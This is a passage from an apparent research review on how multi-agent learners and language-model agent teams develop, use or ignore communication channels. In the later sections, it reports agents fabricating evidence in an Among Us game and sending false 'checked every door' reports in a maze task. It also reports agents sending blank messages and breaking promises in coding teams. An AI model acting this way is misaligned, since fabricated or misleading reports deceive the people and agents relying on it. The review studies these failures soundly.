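RIAL failed to learn this game, while DIAL with shared parameters succeeded by using a binary code for the digits. According to Foerster and colleagues, DIAL can adjust a message to improve a reward many steps later because the correction passes back through every step in between. But they compared the training methods on a game of fixed length, so their experiment does not show whether RIAL would have succeeded with a single four-bit message.

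Lin and colleagues' picture-naming game suggests that a larger vocabulary might not have helped in multi-step MNIST. The game copies that task's design but allows far more than ten messages at every step, so a speaker can name its picture in a single message just before the listener has to answer. Separate learners still did about as well as agents that guess. Unaided learners also failed in Eccles and colleagues' digit-summing game, which takes only one step, yet more than a quarter of the unaided learners' runs succeeded in the 500-step Treasure Hunt. A long delay is evidently not necessary for failure and does not always cause it.

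The most controlled test of longer gaps between messages is Unger and Bruni's BabyAI study, which compared gaps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 64 steps on the same task. Messages helped less when the speaker could send them less often. Most of the loss had already occurred at 8 steps, since the results for 8 and 64 were very similar.

A longer gap also means fewer messages, so the speaker might not have been able to say enough. This is unlikely in the simplest version, where the object is in an open area of 6 × 6 cells and has at most 120 possible positions relative to the listener. Each message had eight symbols, which would allow 256 different messages even with only two possible values per symbol, so one message at the start could have given the exact position.

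With one message per episode, the agents learned something much cruder: the listener responded to the most common message by walking to the wall and following it around the room. The channel had room for a better code, so the agents either failed to learn one or failed to act on it. Unger and Bruni suspect that the listener's estimates, which were the speaker's only reward, became less accurate, and this may be part of the cause. The listener also had to carry out a long plan while seeing almost nothing, which makes movement harder even with a perfect description of the route.

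### Three prisoners and four

The best-known evidence on how the number of agents affects the problem comes from the switch riddle of Foerster and colleagues. Each day, one randomly chosen prisoner visits a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees whether the light is on, sets the switch, and can announce that every prisoner has visited. The reward is 1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 without an announcement. With n prisoners, the game lasts at most 4n − 6 days.

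RIAL agents that did not share parameters solved the riddle with three prisoners. When there were four, they did no better than agents without a channel, while RIAL agents that shared parameters did better. Foerster and colleagues conclude that agents have difficulty learning the same code independently.

They also calculate how many policies the agents have to search. On any day, a prisoner is outside the room, in the room with the light off, or in the room with the light on. This makes 3^t possible histories by day t. For each history, the prisoner chooses between two actions and two positions of the switch, or four options. The number of joint policies for n agents and T days is

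4^[n(3^(T+1) − 3)/2].

| | 3 prisoners | 4 prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 6 | 10 |
| Policies for one agent | 4^1,092 | 4^88,572 |
| Joint policies | 4^3,276 | 4^354,288 |
| Reward for announcing on the last day | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Highest possible reward | 0.74 | 0.78 |

One version of the paper by Foerster and colleagues gives 4^88572 as the total for four agents, but this is the count for a single agent. Both counts are also too high because they include histories in which the prisoner is outside the room and has no choice to make. Leaving these out reduces each exponent by about a third.

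Most of the increase comes from the longer game. Going from 6 to 10 days multiplies the exponent by about 81, while adding the fourth prisoner multiplies it by only 4/3.

The last two rows of the table follow from the chance that everyone has visited by the final day, which is 74% with three prisoners and 78% with four. Always announcing on the final day requires no messages, and it earns slightly more with four prisoners. A good code can therefore add at most 0.22 with four prisoners, compared with 0.26 with three. This smaller gain also makes the four-prisoner game harder to learn, for a reason unrelated to grounding.

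### One listener, several codes

Adding agents can still cause a separate problem, because speakers that learn separately may each develop a different code. If two speakers each pick a perfect code for K states at random, using the same K messages, they have a 1 in K! chance of picking the same one. With four states, the chance is 1 in 24 for two speakers and 1 in 331,776 for five speakers to all pick the same code.

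When speakers use different codes, a listener that can tell them apart has to learn each code separately. If it cannot tell them apart, conflicting codes make the messages useless. In the two-door game, for example, two speakers with opposite codes would send "a" equally often for both doors. The light switch is anonymous too, since a prisoner who finds the light on cannot know who turned it on. Parameter sharing solves the problem by giving all the prisoners the same code. But it also lets one network learn from every prisoner's experience, so the success of parameter sharing does not prove that conflicting codes were the main obstacle.

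In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, listeners in populations with fixed roles received only the photographs and a word, without the speaker's identity. The speakers relied on different words, so listeners could learn all their codes as one large dictionary with few conflicts. Agreement fell as the vocabulary grew because spare words let each speaker keep its own code. Learning so many codes was slow. With 100 words, populations with fixed roles needed about 20 million interactions to reach 95% success, while agents that took both roles needed about 500,000.

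### When more agents do little harm

A growing population does not have to develop more codes, because when a listener already understands one speaker, a newcomer earns more by using the same code. *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019) found that two agents that both spoke and listened developed a separate code for each direction, and that a common code appeared only with three or more agents. A likely reason is that an agent with a single partner can speak one code and understand another without trouble. The study found no harm from larger communities.

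*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* also compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with an average of 100,000 interactions per agent. Success fell only from 99.0% with 10 agents to 97.4% with 100 and 95.9% with 1,000, while agreement stayed between 91% and 92%. The larger populations were still catching up when training ended. These results are the strongest evidence that communication does not break down with more agents, although the conditions were favourable. The listener chose between only two objects, learned the right answer after a failure and practised imitating the speaker.

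Researchers have also tested whether larger populations develop better codes. In preliminary experiments, *To Populate is To Regulate* (2019) found that codes from a population represented images better than codes from a single pair. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* found no consistent improvement from size alone. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that later studies tried to restore the benefit by making agents differ or by changing the ties between senders and receivers, and that larger populations then developed more structured codes in at least one case. These studies measure the quality of codes among agents that already communicate, so they provide little evidence about whether a larger team would start using its channel.

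### Separating communication from control

Longer tasks and larger teams are harder for reasons unrelated to messages. Agents have to plan further ahead, avoid getting in each other's way and cope with more partners that are still learning. If a team with a channel does worse as the task grows, its communication code may have failed, or the agents may have had more trouble acting on a good one.

*ClusterComm* (2024) tests teams of two, three and four agents that have to coordinate their way through a bottleneck. With two agents, every method found the best solution, even without messages. With three, agents without messages did worse than the others, and with four the gap widened. Communication became more valuable as the team grew, but every method also learned more slowly and less reliably. The messages came from groupings of the sender's internal representations, so the agents did not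 have to learn what to send by trial and error. The results therefore don't show how well a code learned from rewards alone would have worked.

A better-controlled experiment would add a scripted speaker with a fixed code and the same vocabulary at every task length and team size. If teams with the scripted speaker kept succeeding while teams with a learned code got worse, the growing gap would measure how hard it is to find a code. Chauhan and Bera made this comparison in three robot tasks, but the tasks differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of length or team size.

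*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* offers a rougher version of the test. On the larger grid, agents that learned a one-bit code lost more than half their success rate, while agents that sent compressed plans lost very little. This suggests that learning to communicate became harder. But the plan messages were also much longer, and one bit may have been too little for the larger grid.

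## What happens when messages are grounded from outside?

If agents ignore their channel because messages lack grounding, supplying the grounding should get them to use the channel. Several research groups have tried this by giving the speaker a way to form messages that doesn't depend on trial and error, such as describing what it sees, and leaving the listener to learn how to use the messages.

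Success would support the grounding explanation without proving it. A speaker that describes what it sees also behaves more consistently than one that learns from rewards, and this consistency alone might help the listener.

### Learning to describe

Lin and colleagues give each agent its own networks and pass no gradients between agents. At every time step, each agent does the following:

1. An image network turns the agent's partial view of the world into a list of numbers, its features φ.
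2. An encoder compresses the features into a message of ten binary symbols, which allows 1,024 different messages.
3. A decoder inside the same agent tries to recover the features from the message alone.
4. The agent broadcasts the message, and the others receive it at the next step.
5. The agent combines its own features with the messages it has just received, and a policy network with a memory chooses an action.

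An encoder and decoder that learn together in this way form an autoencoder. They minimise the reconstruction error

‖φ − φ̂‖²,

where φ̂ is the decoder's guess. To adjust the encoder despite the discrete symbols, training calculates the correction as if they were real-valued, as Havrylov and Titov did.

The reward trains only listening and acting, so the speaker isn't rewarded when a message helps or penalized when the listener misreads it. However, the agent uses the same image features to produce messages and choose actions, so the reward may still influence what the messages describe.

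In the two-door game, a speaker that had to recover the prize's position from a single letter would learn to send a different letter for each door, and the listener could then learn the code on its own.

### Results on three tasks

The picture-naming task, the CIFAR game, is named after a standard collection of small photographs. The pictures come from ten categories and each correct answer earns 0.5, so guessing earns about 0.1. In RedBlueDoors, opening the red door and then the blue one earns 1, while opening the blue one first ends the episode with no reward. In FindGoal, the search task, three agents look for a goal on a 15 × 15 grid with 25 obstacles and get an extra reward when all of them have reached it.

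Lin and colleagues trained each kind of agent ten times and tested every run on 100 episodes.

| Messages | CIFAR game, reward | RedBlueDoors, reward | FindGoal, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Learned from reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Learned from reward, with signalling and listening goals | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Autoencoded | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

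Agents that sent autoencoded messages did best on every task and almost solved RedBlueDoors. They also appeared to listen. Once one agent had opened the red door, the other's actions became much less random, which didn't happen without the autoencoder. The researchers did not feed the agents altered messages, so this evidence is indirect. But the doors are on opposite sides of the map and each agent sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it, so the second agent could hardly have noticed the open door without being told.

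The CIFAR result is much weaker, with a reward of 0.348, well above guessing but far below 1. Message size probably isn't the cause, because agents that sent each other their full internal state as real numbers scored 0.346. A more likely obstacle is learning to recognise categories of pictures from a reward alone, which better messages would not fix.

An earlier experiment, in *Emergent Communication with World Models* (Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, 2020), comes closer to the two-door game. A speaker sees a map with a flag in one of two corridors, and a listener has to find the flag. In the simplest version the listener just guesses the corridor, yet the ordinary agents still failed to develop a useful code. They succeeded when the speaker was also rewarded during training for using a variety of messages from which a decoder could reconstruct the map. Only the flag's position changed from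 map to map, so a good description had to include it. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers moved the flag further away, so grounding the speaker's messages evidently doesn't remove the difficulty of a long task.

### Aligning messages across agents

Autoencoding gives each agent its own code, so every listener in FindGoal has to learn two codes, one for each partner. Lo and Sengupta (2022), in *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, proposed a training objective that pushes agents towards a common code. It treats messages from the same episode as partial views of the same situation, which should be more similar to each other than to messages from other episodes.

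The later version, Lo, Foerster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, compares messages sent within five time steps of each other. If m is one message, H is the set of messages close to it in the same episode, and K is the set of all other messages in the training batch, the agent minimises

L(m) = −(1/|H|) Σₕ log [ exp(m·h/η) / Σₖ exp(m·k/η) ].

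The messages are lists of real numbers, scaled so that m·h is 1 when two messages are identical. The setting η controls how sharply the loss distinguishes degrees of similarity. With η at 0.1, the value the researchers used, a message with a similarity of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much in the sum as one with a similarity of 0.5. Each agent calculates the loss from messages it has sent and received, so it needs no access to its partners' networks. The reward does not train the part of the network that writes messages.

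Lo and colleagues compared this method with autoencoding in a hunting game where four predators that can't see one another have to surround each of two prey on all four sides. Contrastive agents caught both prey in 66.7% of test episodes, autoencoding agents in 51.7% and agents without a channel in 48.3%. Each percentage comes from six training runs with ten test episodes each, so there was practically no difference between autoencoding agents, which succeeded in 31 of 60 episodes, and agents without a channel, which succeeded in 29.

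Autoencoding helped more in a harder version of FindGoal, where agents saw only 3 × 3 cells instead of 7 × 7. In this version, agents with any kind of channel did better than agents without one, and the contrastive method did best. This retest used messages of four real numbers instead of ten binary symbols, so it does not exactly repeat the original experiment.

To find out whether the agents shared a code, the researchers showed them the same observations and compared their messages. The average similarity was between 0.92 and 0.98 for contrastive agents and between 0.80 and 0.89 for autoencoding agents. But because every number in a message lies between 0 and 1, even two unrelated messages with evenly spread values would have a similarity of about 0.8. The autoencoding agents' messages may therefore have had much less in common than their scores suggest.

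Contrastive messages also contained more information about the goal's location. A separate network could use them to predict which of five regions held the goal 91% of the time, compared with 76% for autoencoded messages. This may be because the goal stays in place for a whole episode, so its location helps to tell episodes apart. Contrastive training may help less with information that changes from moment to moment.

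Neither method produced a language that agents from separate runs could use together. When Lo and colleagues mixed such agents in FindGoal, the mixed teams needed about 470 to 480 of the 512 available steps with either method.

### Borrowing a human language

A code can also come from outside the team altogether. LangGround, the system in Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, takes it from a language model. Language-model agents first play a text version of the task, and the researchers record what they write in each situation. The reinforcement learners then train on the original task. Their messages are vectors of 256 numbers, and an extra loss pulls each vector towards the numerical representation, or embedding, of the recorded sentence:

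L = 1 − cos(c, e).

Here c is the agent's message and e is the embedding of what a language-model agent wrote after the same observation and action. The loss is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction. One group of learned messages lay closest to the sentence "moving down from (0, 3)".

LangGround did about as well as autoencoding in two versions of a hunting game. It finished a more complicated search-and-rescue task in fewer steps than any other method. These results come from three training runs per method, and the agents shared parameters.

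When the researchers supplied sentences for only some situations, the team of agents performed worse, and its messages in the situations without sentences resembled human language less. The similarity fell from 0.775 with full grounding to 0.188 when only a quarter of the situations had sentences. This pattern is consistent with grounding helping, but the sentences came from agents that already played the task well, and the researchers acknowledge that the data guided the learners' actions as well as their messages.

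In a test with unfamiliar partners, two trained agents teamed up with one language-model agent, which could understand LangGround's messages once they were translated into sentences but could not understand autoencoded ones. In the easier hunting game, LangGround teams averaged 8.5 steps and autoencoding teams 10.3. In search and rescue, the autoencoding teams were faster, averaging 20.3 steps against LangGround's 23.2. Each average covers only 24 episodes with widely varying results, so neither difference is reliable.

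In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) taught agents a language directly. A program labelled each observation with a short phrase describing, for example, the direction of any visible prey. The agents learned to produce and understand these phrases while learning the task. Each agent had its own parameters, but training used centralised estimates of future reward.

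These agents did best on all five tasks, over seven runs each. LangGround-style messages usually came second. But when two agents had to find and occupy landmarks of the same colour, those messages worked no better than silence, while an ordinary learned code nearly matched the taught language. Grounded messages can apparently omit or obscure information the listener needs.

The researchers also inserted their own messages to test whether the taught language affected behaviour. Agents told of prey to the north moved north more often than agents that received no message. The effect was less clear for some directions, especially west, because these agents already tended to go west.

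### How large is the gain in later comparisons?

*Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined autoencoding, contrastive alignment and sentences from a language model. The combination needed 4.5 steps on average in the hunting game, fewer than any single method. But autoencoding alone was barely better than IC3Net, an ungrounded system in which gradients pass between agents.

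| Study and measure | No channel | Ungrounded messages | Autoencoded messages | Other grounded messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, reward in RedBlueDoors | 0.123 | 0.174 | 0.984 | – |
| Lo and colleagues, both prey caught | 48.3% | 33.3% (DIAL) | 51.7% | 66.7% (contrastive) |
| Du and colleagues, steps in the hunting game | 6.6 | 5.5 (IC3Net) | 5.4 | 5.3 (LangGround), 4.5 (combined) |
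| *SCALE-COMM*, approximate steps in FindGoal | – | – | 215 | 175 (contrastive) |

The very large benefit in RedBlueDoors has not appeared in these later tasks, partly because the comparisons differ. Lin and colleagues compared autoencoding with fully separate learners, which is the relevant comparison for the grounding explanation. In IC3Net and DIAL, the listener's error corrects the speaker, which gives them another way to make a channel useful. The tasks also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. Silent agents already caught both prey in almost half of the episodes, but they failed at RedBlueDoors nearly every time.

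Recent methods often make this test harder to interpret. *SCALE-COMM* reports that its system reached the goal in about 120 steps, the best result in its comparison, but its agents exchange no explicit messages when they act, so the result doesn't show that better messages helped. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) train messages to help predict what agents will observe next. Their agents share parameters and learn with a joint estimate of the team's reward, so it is unclear whether agents that learn separately would benefit.

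### Letting the reward train the speaker too

An autoencoded speaker is not trained on the reward, so it cannot learn which details matter to its partner. Lin and colleagues added a second policy network, which received the autoencoded representation and learned from the reward what to send. Performance got worse in the CIFAR game and RedBlueDoors and stayed about the same in FindGoal.

They suggest that what the speaker sees is poorly correlated with the reward its messages bring. The network's two training goals may then conflict, and the speaker and listener again have to explore together. Training for up to a million iterations didn't help. Neither did alternating between the two goals, with one part of the network frozen while the other learned.

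The second policy network still received a grounded representation of the world, but it could turn that representation into any message, so the listener no longer had a dependable code to learn. Grounding what the speaker knows is therefore not enough if the speaker still has to discover by trial and error how to express it.

Results from other systems are mixed. Lo and colleagues passed the listener's gradients back to autoencoding and contrastive speakers, which generally made them worse, though not in FindGoal. *SCALE-COMM* found that the same change helped in FindGoal, cutting the time from about 215 steps to 200 with autoencoding and from 175 to 140 with the contrastive method. LangGround also trains its messages on the reward, with no apparent loss. Its developers think this is because the recorded sentences come from agents that already know how to do the task, so the sentences and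 the reward favour similar behaviour.

### Is it the grounding or the consistency?

Grounding methods change several things at once. They link messages to observations, make the speaker more predictable, and remove its need to find a code by trial and error. They may also improve the agent's perception.

Better perception explains part of the benefit in at least one case. Toquebiau and colleagues taught some agents the language but gave them no channel, and these agents still did better than silent agents that had not learned it. Lin and colleagues do not report a test of agents that trained an autoencoder but sent no messages, so better perception might have contributed in RedBlueDoors and FindGoal. It cannot explain the gain in the CIFAR game, because the two pictures are drawn independently and even perfect perception of its own picture gives an agent no information about its partner's.

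Consistency is harder to separate from grounding. Bogin and colleagues' listeners learned a fixed random code even though its messages did not describe the goals. In a related comparison in Lin and colleagues' appendix, each agent sent a small set of features that its policy network had learned for choosing actions, instead of autoencoding its observation.

| Messages | CIFAR game, reward | RedBlueDoors, reward | FindGoal, steps |
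|---|---|---|---|
| Policy features, smaller final layer | 0.129 | 0.714 | 160.0 |
| Policy features, first few only | 0.092 | 0.739 | 228.6 |
| Autoencoded | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

In RedBlueDoors, these by-products of acting were about as useful as messages trained with the signalling and listening goals. An agent has to represent whether the red door is open in order to act, and its partner needs the same information. In the CIFAR game, the speaker doesn't need the category of its own picture, so its policy is unlikely to represent it. In FindGoal, the features may have indicated which way to move from the speaker's position, which is of little use to an agent elsewhere.

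Reconstruction therefore makes the speaker send different messages for different observations, which consistency alone does not guarantee. A better test would include a speaker with fixed random weights. Its code would be perfectly consistent, but it might send the same message for situations that the listener needs to tell apart. If autoencoding still did much better, the advantage would have to come from what the messages contain.

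The results show more clearly that agents can communicate without agreeing on a code. Lin and colleagues trained each autoencoder separately, so nothing made two agents use the same symbols for the same things, and they still almost solved RedBlueDoors. The listener needed a reliable link between each speaker's messages and the world. Contrastive agents had more similar codes and did better, which suggests that a common code helps. But their messages also contained different information from the autoencoders' messages, so the comparison does not show how much the similarity contributed.

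If grounding messages from outside gets agents to communicate, that does not show that a lack of grounding caused the earlier failure. A centralised critic got agents to communicate in the landmark task, and DIAL did so in several others, though neither method grounded the messages in advance. Chauhan and Bera's learned sender also improved greatly when it started with a listener that already understood a code.

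### When describing everything is a mistake

Suppose the speaker in the two-door game can send only one letter and sees a picture whose pixels are each 0 or 1. One pixel shows where the prize is, and ten others show the colour of the wall, which is black or white at random. With the usual odds, the prize pixel has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the wall pixels have a total variance of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5.

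| What the letter describes | Remaining reconstruction error | Best reward for the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | 2.50 | 1.0 |
| Wall | 0.24 | 0.6 |

An autoencoder would describe the wall. The message would be grounded and perfectly consistent, and the listener would be right to ignore it.

In Lin and colleagues' system, the autoencoder reconstructs learned features instead of pixels, so the reward could train the network to encode less about walls. That would help only if the speaker's own actions depended on where the prize was. The speaker in this game never opens a door, so rewarding its actions wouldn't train the network to favor the prize over the wall.

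A larger message could include both, but the listener would then have to learn which part mattered. Toquebiau and colleagues found that agents that sent their complete observations did worse than agents that sent short phrases, even though the observations contained more information. Du and colleagues got better results in the harder hunting game when they gave reconstruction little weight at first and increased it during training. The average time was 8.71 steps, compared with 9.62 when the weight was constant.

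Lin and colleagues also point out that their method assumes all the agents have the same architecture and autoencoding goal. If one agent learned its messages from rewards instead, its listeners would face the original grounding problem again. The method suits agents with shared interests, because an autoencoded speaker reports what it observes whether or not this helps it earn rewards. In the task with an eavesdropper, autoencoding would not train the speaker to use a code that only its partner could read.

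## Do agents built on language models escape the problem?

Agents built on language models don't have to invent a code, because they have already learned one from text that people wrote. In the two-door game, such a speaker could write "the prize is behind the left door", and the listener could interpret the sentence at once. English rules out the opposite code, just as it does for Sally and her employer, so neither agent has to wait for the other to develop a matching habit by chance.

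But the rewards stay the same. A listener that ignores the sentence and opens the left door still earns 0.6. If the speaker names the correct door only 55% of the time, ignoring it is the better policy, even if its English is clear. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) lists three requirements for agents that hold different information: the message's form must preserve what the decision needs, the sender must select and send the relevant evidence, and the recipient must use it correctly. Agents that share a language can still fail at each of these.

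### Facts that nobody mentions

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested whether teams of language models tell each other what they know. In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge. The facts shared by all four agents favour the wrong places. Each agent also has one private fact, for example that the river has almost reached the bridge, and the private facts together point to the right place. The agents don't know that their information differs.

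Across 65 tasks and 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. When the researchers added everything each agent knew to its first message on 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the teams failed mainly because their members didn't share what they knew.

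Groups of people made a similar mistake on three of the tasks. They chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% when everyone had all the facts. Missing grounding cannot explain this failure, since people and language models both understood the words. Discussion also helped less in larger teams, even though their members shared a language. It added 34.8 percentage points with three agents and 0.6 with seven, but the larger teams worked on different tasks.

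### Learning to send first

Reward can teach agents to send the information other agents need. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained "swarms" of language-model agents that decide when to send and read messages. In the first task, each of four agents gets a number from 1 to 99, and at least one agent has to return all four in order. The prompt explains that the agents must share their numbers and includes an example message. If any agent succeeds, the whole team earns a reward of up to 1, with a small deduction for the amount of text it generated.

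Success rose from 1.6% before training to 93.2% after. In the first 20 updates, 53% of failed teams had an agent that never sent a message, and another 17% had one that only asked for other agents' numbers. Unread messages accounted for 10% of failures. By the end, each agent broadcast its number about once, nearly always before reading anything. Most of the remaining failures were copying errors by agents that had received every number.

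When each agent was rewarded only for its own answer, success reached just 12.5%. Jha and colleagues call this a social dilemma because sharing a number helps the other agents but not the sender. Late in training, agents that never sent a message gave the right answer 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did. But the silent agents did not seem to be withholding their numbers on purpose. They mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of their turns, and in 47% they planned to send their number, but a notification interrupted many of them before they could. Of the agents interrupted during their first turn, 54% never sent a message, compared with 16% of the others. The individual reward gave them little reason to send their number despite the interruption.

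A lack of grounding cannot explain this silence, because the other agents would have understood the messages. The grounding explanation does predict that agents that already have a code will succeed under a shared reward, as these did. But their success is weak support for it, because all the agents were copies of one model with shared parameters, and Jha and colleagues did not run a version with meaningless symbols.

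Shared meaning also did not remove the difficulty of larger teams. The advantage of the shared reward over the individual one shrank from 84.9 percentage points with six agents to 17.7 with twelve. If each number reaches a given agent with probability q, that agent receives all the others with probability

q^(N − 1),

where N is the number of agents. With q at 0.95, this is 0.86 for four agents and 0.46 for sixteen.

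### More messages, little more success

In the second task, four agents each search their own copy of a maze for the exit. Every junction has three doors leading further in, and the exit is at one of 27 dead ends. The first agent to find it wins for the team. Any agent could succeed alone, but the agents can use messages to avoid searching the same places.

Some teams started from an ordinary language model with no examples of how to search. Jha and colleagues report that the share of these teams that sent no messages fell from 84% to 59% during training. The average number of messages rose from 1.5 to 9.8 per 100 moves, and the teams' success rate rose from 5.7% to 17.1%.

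The extra messages did not seem to help. Teams that sent more were about as likely to succeed as other teams in the same maze at the same stage of training. In early messages, agents often made up the location of an exit they hadn't found. In later ones, they often just asked for help.

Other teams first learned from scripted demonstrations, in which explorers announced the branch they would search next and reported branches they had finished. The table shows how often four agents found the exit in new mazes.

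| Starting point and training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, with messages | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary model, four agents working alone | 12.0% | 15.1% |
| Demonstrations with messages, shared reward | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Demonstrations with messages, individual reward | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Demonstrations with messages, then no channel | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Demonstrations without messages, four agents working alone | 81.8% | 80.2% |

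Without demonstrations, teams with a channel started out performing much worse than agents working alone and never overtook them. Much of their improvement may have come from learning not to let the messaging tools distract them. Even after training, these teams nearly always started with the first door on the list, so they were not using messages to split up the search.

Removing the channel from teams that had seen demonstrations lowered performance by 19 percentage points, but this exaggerates the value of messages because those agents had learned from explorers that relied on messages to divide the maze. In a fairer comparison, teams with messages beat agents that had learned from silent explorers by 9.4 points. That difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although a 7.3-point difference with six agents was.

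Reinforcement learning also changed little about how the teams with demonstrations communicated. They kept the two kinds of message they had copied. They read 98% of messages from the start, but did not always act on them. After reading that a teammate had claimed a door at the same junction, agents chose a different door 58% of the time, compared with the 67% expected from choosing at random among three doors. However, some agents had already announced their own choice before they read the claim.

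### When to believe a report

Agents that read and understand messages can be misled by them. In the teams with demonstrations, reports of an empty branch were always correct if the sender had visited every room in it. If the sender had seen half of the branch or less, 13% of the reports were false because the exit was in that branch. In 65% of these false reports, the sender wrote that it had checked every door.

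Teams in which an agent read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams. The false reports probably did not cause the whole difference, because long searches are more likely to fail anyway and also produce more reports, any of which could be false. The share of teams affected by false reports fell only from 12.0% to 10.0% after training, a difference that could be due to chance.

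A listener that avoids a branch because of a false report shows positive listening, and the message means the same to both agents. But the listener has no way to tell a checked report from a guess.

### Rewarding listening and speaking separately

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which players must decide whom to believe. In their version of *Among Us*, four crewmates carry out tasks while a hidden imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the surviving players each speak twice and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks.

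A win or loss at the end says little about whether any particular message was useful, so the researchers added two training signals. The first is for listening. Before the discussion and after each message, the game asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for, and training minimises

L_listen = −log π(q | h),

where q is a vote for the real imposter and h is everything the crewmate has seen and heard. The second signal rewards the speaker according to how its message changes these votes:

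r_speak = B_after − B_before.

B is the sum of the living crewmates' probabilities of voting for the real imposter. If a message raises this probability from 0.3 to 0.5 for each of three crewmates, the speaker gets a reward of 0.6.

Untrained models won less than 20% of games. Training on the game's own reward raised the win rate considerably, and adding a listening signal and a speaking reward doubled it. The listening signal produced most of that second gain, and the speaking reward added little. The crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games against imposters trained to exploit their weaknesses.

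When trained only on the game's reward, crewmates voted for other players at random, even when they started out able to identify imposters. A crewmate can vote correctly and still lose, or vote wrongly and win, so the reward was a poor guide to whom to believe. Learning signals can therefore be too noisy to learn from even when the words already have meaning, which weakens the case for blaming such noise on missing grounding.

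The results do not show how much of the gain came from messages. The listening signal also trains crewmates to draw conclusions from events they saw, such as a killing. Both signals also require information that separate learners would lack, either the imposter's identity or the other crewmates' voting probabilities.

Reward could damage communication too. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes learned to say nothing and vote out whoever spoke, who was always the imposter. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed. They also had to penalise the models for drifting from ordinary English. When the penalty was too weak, the crewmates began producing random words and stopped improving. This bears on grounding because it shows that agents can lose a shared language during training.

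The speaking reward also didn't require honesty. Crewmates often made up evidence that would persuade the others to eject the right player.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes another way training can reduce communication. It studied pairs of agents in which one plans and the other carries out the reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning agent often sent blank messages and had much less influence than its partner. Instructions not to do this helped only partly.

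### How often do agents disregard each other?

Estimates depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified failures in 1,642 records of language-model teams. Ignoring another agent's input made up 1.90% of the failures they labelled, and withholding information made up 0.85%. These are shares of all labelled failures, so they do not show how many teams had either problem.

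Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found failures to correct an error in 94.9% of 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. A debate that ends wrongly has nearly always failed to correct something, so a comparison with successful debates is more useful. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but failures of correction appeared in only 37% of the successful debates. The category also includes cases where nobody offered a correction, so it is broader than ignoring a message.

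The most direct evidence comes from programming. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same software, separate workspaces, and a channel for messages. The agents spent up to 20% of their steps communicating, which reduced conflicts between their edits but did not significantly increase their success rate. The researchers examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other acted as if it hadn't been told. In another 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

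In *Silo-Bench* (2026), which gives each agent part of the data for a calculation, agents also exchanged messages actively but often failed to combine what they had learned. In one run with 100 agents, an agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 others. Agents combined facts well in the forced-disclosure experiment, but their teams were much smaller and their decisions simpler.

These agents all shared a language, so their failures show that agents can waste a channel for reasons other than missing grounding, but not why agents that start without a code fail. A direct test would train the same language models on the number-sorting task twice, once with ordinary number words and once with a private random vocabulary for each agent. If the models failed to learn only with the private vocabularies, the difference would measure how much shared meaning contributes to learning.
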